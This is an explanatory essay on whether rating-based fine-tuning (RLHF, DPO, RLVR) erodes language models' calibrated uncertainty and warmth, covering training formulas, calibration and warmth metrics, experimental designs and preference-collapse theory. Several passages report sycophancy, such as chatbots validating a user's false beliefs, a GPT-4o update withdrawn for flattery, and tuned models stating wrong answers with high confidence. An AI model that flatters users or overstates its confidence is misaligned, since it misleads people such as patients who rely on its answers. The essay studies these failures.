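# Does fine-tuning on ratings erode calibrated uncertainty and warmth in language models?

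## Training on ratings and the capacities in question

Rating-based fine-tuning is any training that makes a language model more likely to give answers that score well with paid raters, with users, or with a second model that predicts their judgements. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers apply this training to models that have already learned to predict text, and it shapes much of a modern chatbot's manner. Because ratings reflect people's impressions of an answer, the training may also weaken behaviour that raters undervalue. The two behaviours considered here are honest expression of uncertainty and warmth towards the person asking.

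Medical conversations need both calibrated uncertainty and warmth. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) reports that patients now look up symptoms, test results and treatment options with ChatGPT and other general chatbots. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers OpenAI's announcement of a dedicated space for medical records in ChatGPT. For example, a woman might paste in a scan report that mentions a small nodule on one lung and write that she is terrified it is cancer. A good reply has to tell her that the report alone cannot settle the matter, explain which further facts would, and respond to her fear with kindness.

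InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned its manner mostly from judgements on requests very different from chat. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45.6% of the customer prompts in the model's comparison data were requests to generate text, and 8.4% were chat.

### From base model to chatbot

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. It has no settled manner of responding, because its training text contains many. Given the woman's message, it may continue as a doctor would, as strangers on a forum would, or by writing more of her message.

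Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of a model's responses by training it to imitate example answers that people write. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers and most of the roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be correct, because all the answers the rater saw may be wrong. Raters also judge manner only relative to the alternatives, so if none of the answers to the lung question admits any doubt, the ranking teaches the model nothing about admitting doubt. Raters may mark one answer as slightly or much better than another, but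 developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or a loss before training.

The rater is usually not the person who asked, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors could misjudge what a customer had wanted. The contractors' priorities also changed between training and evaluation. When labelling training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which is the order that suits the frightened patient. The evaluation guidelines named therapy and medical advice among the high-stakes subjects where extra helpfulness could not make up for a loss of truth.

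Even 33,000 ranked prompts cover very little of what a model might write, so developers fit a reward model to them. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links these scores to human choices:

$$\Pr(\text{rater picks } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

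Here $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\Delta$ the winner's lead in score. Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that a rater picks the leader. Fitting the reward model means minimising the pairwise loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no absolute meaning. *Lecture 8*, published alongside Lambert's book, stresses that each score combines many qualities, including helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A point lost for coldness and a point gained for sounding expert cancel out.

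In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

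where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The second term is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the model could wander into kinds of text where the reward model's scores no longer track what raters think, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

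Companies usually run this sequence more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the comparisons, safety policies and reward models. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning therefore compares two points in a longer training process.

### DPO, thumbs and checkable answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the goal above has an exact solution:

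$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The ideal model takes each answer's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a pairwise loss written directly in terms of the language model:

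$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer.

DPO training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't require a reinforcement-learning loop or new answers generated during training. However, it uses the same human judgements as RLHF, including any biases in them. RLHF, DPO and related methods are collectively called preference optimisation.

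Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate a single answer instead of comparing it with another, and some algorithms can train on these ratings directly. A user knows what she meant to ask, which a contractor has to guess, but she also cares whether the answer agrees with her. Lambert lists as an open problem in data collection whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of teaching the model to please.

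Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes human opinion from the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the method. It keeps the drift penalty but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. In mathematics, the function compares the final number with the known solution; in instruction-following, it tests whether the answer meets a stated constraint. A correct answer earned ten points and any other answer earned nothing, so hesitant and confident answers score the same if both are correct or both are wrong. There is no equally simple check for whether a reply comforted a frightened person.

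Released chatbots are trained on a mix of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on a base model, followed by reinforcement learning with several weighted rewards, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Because ratings are only one part of this training, it is hard to attribute a released chatbot's habits to them without a controlled comparison.

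### Confidence, warmth and sycophancy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A chatbot that gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence is calibrated at that level if about seventy are right, and overconfident if only fifty are. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish token confidence from stated confidence. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which software can read but users normally never see. Stated confidence is what the answer expresses, as a number or in words. The two can differ. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.55 to the word "benign" and still write "This nodule is benign" without qualification.

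In ordinary prose, writers express confidence largely through small phrases. A hedge (some papers call it a weakener), such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", signals uncertainty, and a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", signals certainty. Hedging is honest when it matches the actual chance of error, so more hedging is not always more honest. In their evaluation guidelines, Ouyang and colleagues use the example of a question asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, so an answer that the matter is "not totally clear" would mislead, and raters were to favour an answer that rejects the premise.

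Warmth is the degree to which an answer leads the user to infer friendliness and good intent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, treat it as a matter of style, and they rewrote chatbot answers to sound warmer while conveying the same content. Part of an attentive manner depends less on tone than on what researchers call grounding acts, which are the things two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Examples include asking what the radiologist recommended and acknowledging what the woman has just written.

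Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues test for it by adding a false belief to a question. For example, a user asks for the capital of France and suggests it is London. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, to include validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, in its account of a GPT-4o update it withdrew within days.

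A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, or sycophantic without being warm, though people easily confuse the two because both please. Suppose the woman adds that she will skip her follow-up scan, since a nodule that small is surely nothing. A warm reply could still contradict her, saying that it is natural to want this over with and that most small nodules turn out harmless, but that she should have the scan because it is how doctors find the ones that don't. The reply "Correct. No scan needed." would be sycophantic and have no warmth. Training may still link the two traits. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model that learns from human conversation could pick up this habit along with warmth.

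### Lost, dormant or misplaced

The claim that fine-tuning "erodes" one of these capacities can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence and a different repair.

In the most literal sense of "erode", the model loses the ability, and no instruction, example or rephrasing brings the behaviour back. For calibration, this would mean that neither the chatbot's words nor its token probabilities separate answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives preventing it as the usual reason for the drift penalty. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage as a second safeguard against lost skills. Only further training, or an outside system that does the same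 job, can make up for a lost ability.

An ability can also be dormant, meaning that the model still has it but rarely shows it by default. For example, the chatbot declares the nodule benign, but gives a sensible figure if the woman asks how sure it is. The exact solution that DPO builds on gives some reason to expect dormancy. It multiplies every starting probability by a positive factor, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible afterwards, even if it becomes very rare. Real training only approximates that solution and can do harm that the formula leaves out. If an ability is only dormant, a well-chosen instruction may be enough to bring it back.

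Hedging and warmth may also remain common after fine-tuning but appear in the wrong places. A chatbot might hedge a textbook fact about paracetamol with "possibly" and "it may be", then give a disputed prognosis without qualification. It might offer sympathy to someone converting ounces to grams, then answer the terrified woman with a bulleted list. A count of hedges and kind phrases could therefore show no change from before fine-tuning. To detect the problem, researchers have to check whether the chatbot hedges on the answers it gets wrong and is kind when the user needs it.

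A "suppressed behaviour" is one that fine-tuning has made rare by default, whether the underlying ability is lost or dormant. The term is useful because many experiments show only that a behaviour became rarer, without testing whether the model can still produce it.

Measuring erosion also requires a baseline, and the right one differs for calibrated uncertainty and warmth. A base model already assigns probabilities to words, so researchers can compare its token confidence with the finished chatbot's. But a base model has no consistent manner towards users, so the chatbot's warmth is better compared with that of the SFT model, or of the same chatbot after different training.

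## How a loss of calibration, hedging or warmth is measured

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three standard scores for such pairs and their weaknesses. Warmth has no correct answer to compare with, so researchers measure it using human judgements or a proxy for them.

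### Three scores for confidence

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}$ their mean confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

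$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

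Suppose a chatbot gives 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 60 right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is $|0.60 - 0.90| = 0.30$. Each right answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.33. If the chatbot gave 60% every time, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24. It would be perfectly calibrated, even though it gave its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

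| Confidence on 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% and 55% on the same two groups | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

A flat 60% confidence and the 80/40 split have the same ECE, but only the split helps a reader decide which answers to check. Adding 15 points to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, and anyone who knows about the shift can subtract it. If every confidence is flattened to the same number, no rescaling can recover the differences. A rise in ECE with a steady AUROC therefore suggests that the confidence scale is distorted, while a fall in AUROC towards 0.5 suggests that the confidences have lost information about which answers are correct.

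ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and it changes with accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that when reinforcement learning helps a model get more answers right, the gap between its high confidence and its accuracy shrinks mechanically. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a study of the Brier score as a training reward, ordinary RLVR on question answering raised a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy from 16.4% to 61.7% and lowered its ECE from 0.79 to 0.38. But its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

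Published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are not always comparable. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses three versions: one for the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question, one that treats each option separately, and a "semantic" one for open-ended answers.

### Where the confidence comes from

All three scores require a measure of confidence, which researchers can obtain in several ways. Token confidence is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Because long answers would get tiny products, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities instead. For multiple-choice questions, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares only the probabilities of the listed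 options.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text, because the probability of a single answer can be split between wordings such as "benign" and "not cancer". One remedy is to sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. If the meanings vary widely, the model is uncertain. The usual measure of this variation is semantic entropy, but fine-tuning can make it less reliable too. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. When they resampled the tuned models' most confident errors ten times, 68.4% came back as the identical wrong answer.

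Stated confidence is simpler to collect. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 models to answer a question and rate their belief in the answer from 0 to 10. Asking for the rating did not change accuracy. The rating is ordinary generated text, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classes as a report that researchers read from the surface of the answer. It was only weakly related to token confidence, with an average correlation of 0.135 across the classification tasks. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the rating and weakened the correlation further.

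How a model is asked for its confidence can also bias a comparison between base and tuned models. Base models rarely follow instructions, so Zhang and colleagues showed them two worked examples that included confidence scores, while they gave the tuned models a written instruction. They also found that a model's scores move closer to the scores in such examples. Their main comparison found a stated-confidence ECE of 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models, but this difference combines the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

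These measures capture different aspects of erosion. The stated confidence and the hedges matter to the frightened woman with the scan report. A researcher would use token confidence to check whether the model still carries the information that its text leaves out.

A model that reasons at length before answering can also appear well or badly calibrated depending on when its confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems with different methods. In the RLVR copy, confidence at the outset was worse than chance at distinguishing problems the model would solve from those it would not (AUROC 0.32). But confidence over the finished reasoning was useful. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

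### Counting hedges and testing whether they fit

Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate, so the hedges it offers unprompted are closer to what they experience. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, developed a method for counting hedges. They put 284 exam questions to nine chat models with 49 prompts, some of which asked for expressions of certainty. They listed the phrases in the answers that signalled confidence or doubt and wrote text-matching rules to find them. After each round they checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and they repeated the process six times until the rules were over 90% accurate. The final list had 76 expressions of confidence, called strengtheners, and 105 hedges.

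The method is transparent and requires few resources, but the list needs revision for new kinds of text and covers only English. Some phrases fall between certainty and doubt, and readers vary widely in how they interpret them. Zhou and colleagues found that participants in a trivia game relied on answers with no marker nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a strengthener. A model that drops its hedges will therefore sound more certain even if it adds no strengtheners such as "I'm sure".

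Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the markers tracked accuracy. On the exam questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. The markers were somewhat informative, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong.

Research on "faithful calibration" compares a model's words with its own uncertainty instead of with the truth. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score each claim $A$ in an answer on two scales from 0 to 1. Decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, as estimated by a second language model acting as judge. Confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of 20 fresh answers to the same question that do not contradict it. For an answer with $n$ claims,

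$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\big|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\big|$$

If a model states a birth year without hedging, but half of its new answers to the same question give a different year, the faithfulness of that claim is 0.5. Models differ in how often they are uncertain, so Yona and colleagues average the faithfulness score over ten equal bands of confidence. The resulting score, cMFG, gives rare and common levels of confidence the same weight.

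Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for current leading models. The baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, since the average gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is 0.5. But a model that hedges everything equally, with decisiveness fixed at 0.5, has an average gap of 0.25 and scores 0.75, although its hedges don't indicate how confident it is. A cMFG score therefore needs to be reported with the correlation between decisiveness and confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports this correlation, which was weak for most of the 16 models it covers.

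The judge is another source of error. Liu and colleagues compared judges' decisiveness scores with human ratings of the same hedges. Scores from the 2024 paper's set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, while scores from their own set-up had a correlation of 0.665. Two studies can therefore get different results for the same model because their judges score a word like "probably" differently.

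Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. A chatbot that calls the nodule benign without qualification in all 20 samples is perfectly faithful, even if the nodule is malignant.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges consistently, even if with meanings of their own. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated by resampling, over all the sentences that contained it. The averages held up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16, and less well on other datasets, where errors ran from 0.12 to 0.29. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged ones, the rank correlation across datasets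 for one Qwen3 model fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the models' hedges do not reliably reflect their confidence, even when each phrase is interpreted by the model's own usage. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to doubts expressed during long reasoning, which the earlier methods cannot handle.

### Scoring warmth

The main automatic measure of warmth comes from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. It uses GPT-2, an early and freely available language model, to estimate what sort of speaker a text suggests. The calculation for a text $s$ runs as follows:

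1. Cut $s$ to its first 300 characters.
2. Put "The friend said" in front of it and compute the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole string. Do the same with "lover", "mentor" and "idol", and add up the results to get $P_{\text{warm}}(s)$.
3. Repeat with "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" to get $P_{\text{cold}}(s)$.
4. Average each sum over 100 runs and take the logarithm of the ratio:

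$$T_{\text{warmth}}(s) = \log\frac{P_{\text{warm}}(s)}{P_{\text{cold}}(s)}$$

A score of 0.1 means that the text is about 11% more probable after the warm openings than after the cold ones. Cheng and colleagues call this family of scores SocioT, which also includes measures of social closeness, status and gender. The original version, HumT, measures how human a text sounds by comparing "He said" and "She said" with "It said". HumT and warmth scores correlate at only 0.45 in chatbot outputs, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

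To validate the SocioT scores, four students who knew the project each labelled 600 texts, half of them chatbot outputs and half web pages. For warmth, they judged whether each text seemed to come from a warm or a cold speaker. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Texts that the majority labelled warm had significantly higher scores, and the sign of the score matched the labels more often than expected by chance. Because Cheng and colleagues drew the sample from across the whole range of scores, the test is good evidence that SocioT separates clearly warm text from clearly cold text, but weaker evidence that it detects the small shifts that fine-tuning might cause.

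Because only the first 300 characters are scored, a reply to the woman with the lung nodule could open with two sentences of sympathy, turn into a curt list, and still outscore one that explained the report first and comforted her at the end. Subject matter also affects the score. Cheng and colleagues list "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" among the high scorers and "This election used FPTP" among the low ones, so comparisons should use the same prompts throughout. The formula also includes the probability of the opening phrase itself, so common phrases count for more and a score of zero is not necessarily a neutral tone. Another limitation is that GPT-2 reflects mostly American English.

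Small changes in the phrases can alter what the score measures. In their methods, Ibrahim and colleagues list warm openings such as "My friend said", but begin the cold ones with "The". This contrast is close to the one Cheng and colleagues use for social closeness, so the score probably measures both closeness and warmth.

Warmth depends on what the user infers, so people's own ratings are the natural standard for measuring it. Ratings also capture reactions that a probability ratio misses. When Cheng and colleagues paid participants to choose between more and less human-sounding replies, some praised the more human-sounding ones as "friendly", others found them "too friendly", and one objected to an apology from a machine that cannot feel sorry. But human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and an outside rater can only guess how a user, such as a frightened patient, would feel.

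A language model acting as judge can read a whole conversation cheaply and assess whether the sympathy suits the situation. Liu and colleagues had trouble with decisiveness, which suggests that the judge's scores need to be checked against human judgments for each new scoring prompt. The judge is also usually a chat model fine-tuned on ratings, so it may share the bias being studied. Clarifying questions and other grounding acts should be counted separately, because a reply can be affectionate without checking what the user meant.

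### Designs that can show erosion

The most direct way to show that training removed a behaviour is to compare matched checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from successive stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several public model families that allow this. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 have copies from after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training, and Zephyr has a base, an SFT and a DPO version. If hedging is present after SFT but absent after DPO, preference optimisation is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the training data change along with the method at each stage.

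Prompt format is a further confound because chat models, unlike base models, are trained to use a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Huang and colleagues separated the effects of tuning and the template by testing tuned models with and without the template on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B gave 63 such answers as a base model, 1,630 after tuning with the template, and 864 after tuning without it. The corresponding counts for LLaMA-3-8B were 18, 637 and 108.

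Without the template, about 51% of the increase in confident errors remained in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. These figures support a more modest claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. Training raised confident errors at least fourfold in all three models even without the template, but a comparison that ignores the template can badly overstate the effect of the changed weights.

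A sweep over training steps tests copies of a model saved at many points in one training run. A trait that changes steadily across these copies is better evidence of a training effect than a difference between two endpoints. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of their warm fine-tunes at up to eight points and found that SocioT warmth rose mostly in the first two passes through the data, then levelled off. They tested factual reliability only on the original models and the copies saved after two passes, so the sweep shows that warmth rose gradually but can't show whether errors did too. Sweeps can also be confounded by other changes during training, since answers may get shorter and the model may overfit its training data. A researcher who picks the stopping point after seeing the curve can make the result look stronger than it is.

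Control fine-tunes test a suspected cause by repeating the training with only that factor changed. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of their five models on the same conversations with the same settings, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Errors barely rose and sometimes fell, so the harm in the warm versions did not come from fine-tuning itself. The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the estimated rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

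Choosing a neutral control is difficult. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make a model sound less human, and trained a control on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs. The control also sounded less human than the original, probably because the pairs favored less human-sounding responses. Even copies trained on "the same data" can differ in what they learn from. Li and colleagues gave every copy the same problems, but the SFT copy imitated another model's solutions while the RLVR copy learned from its own attempts.

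Researchers can test whether an ability is lost or only dormant by prompting the model to use it. Liu and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. With no instruction about uncertainty, its average cMFG was 0.40 after SFT, 0.40 after DPO and 0.38 after RLVR. With the best prompt for each dataset, the scores were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55. The default score fell slightly while the prompted score rose slightly, as one would expect if the ability were dormant. The differences are small, though, and picking the best of several prompts after seeing the scores guarantees some improvement by luck.

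A prompt can also restore a behaviour only superficially. Yona and colleagues found that models told to hedge when unsure hedged more, but often on answers they were confident about. If a prompt fails to restore a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is lost, since a better prompt might have worked.

Standard benchmarks don't measure any of this because they score only whether the final answer is right. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except for the smallest model on MMLU. Neither test includes a distressed user or one with a mistaken belief. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

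Accuracy scoring can favor a model that expresses less uncertainty, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that answers "I don't know" to 40 of them will score about ten points lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses on those 40.

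## What theory predicts when a rating is maximised

A slight preference among raters can become a near-certainty in a model trained on their ratings. The size of the effect follows from the training goal, which has an exact solution if the model can represent any set of probabilities and training finds the best one.

### The optimum with a drift penalty

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the drift penalty:

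$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The solution that DPO builds on is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. To check that no other model scores higher, solve it for $r(y)$, as DPO does, and substitute the result above. The $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

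The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and raters who see both prefer A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by another 1.5, which raises the probability of A to 69%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises the probability to 98.9%.

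Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the model in the example would give answer B about once in $6 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats every answer's nonzero probability as protection against mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to very few answers, but this gives no practical protection when $\beta$ is small.

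Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ from two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

### When training acts like a lower temperature

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature $T$ raises each answer's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the 60/40 example, training turns odds of 1.5 into $1.5^{1+1/\beta}$, the same odds as sampling the starting model at a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$. Sampling the trained model at a temperature of $1 + 1/\beta$ exactly reverses the change.

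| $\beta$ | Share of answer A after training | Equivalent temperature | Temperature that restores 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.01 | 101 |

Suppose this happened across many two-answer questions on which the starting model was calibrated. At $\beta = 0.1$, answers that are right 60% of the time would now have 98.9% token confidence, a calibration gap of 39 points. But the questions would keep their order from least to most confident, so the AUROC would not change.

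This result depends on the raters' split matching the model's. More generally, the reward has to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the starting probability, at the same rate on every prompt. If 60% of raters prefer B instead, $\beta = 1$ gives an even split and $\beta = 0.1$ reduces A's probability to 2.5%. Raising the temperature moves the probabilities towards an even split but never past it, so no temperature makes A the more likely answer again. If raters prefer A on two questions but by different margins, restoring the original split at $\beta = 0.1$ takes a temperature of 11 where 60% prefer A and 55 where 90% do.

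Chat software also applies temperature to each token, while the formula concerns whole answers. Slocum and colleagues point out that a whole-answer temperature keeps answers in order of probability, but a token-level temperature can change that order. The risk of a nonsensical token also grows with the length of the text. If a higher temperature raises the chance of such a token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 18% to 87%. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model at a temperature of 1.4 broke off a story about a doctor and produced fragments of computer code. The two kinds of temperature are equivalent when the answer is a single letter, so multiple-choice questions are the natural place to test temperature correction on real models.

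### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a drift penalty, the model that maximises reward always gives the answer most raters prefer, even if only 51% prefer it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) states that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

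Theorists disagree about why a model trained with the penalty can still fail to reproduce the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the starting model. At $\beta = 1$ the final odds are the starting odds times the raters' odds, so the model reproduces the raters' split only if it started with even odds. If it started at 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the rarer answer, it still gives the common one 97.7% of the time. They found similarly lopsided odds in Llama-2-7B, where the relative probability of two random answers was usually close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the answers differed in length.

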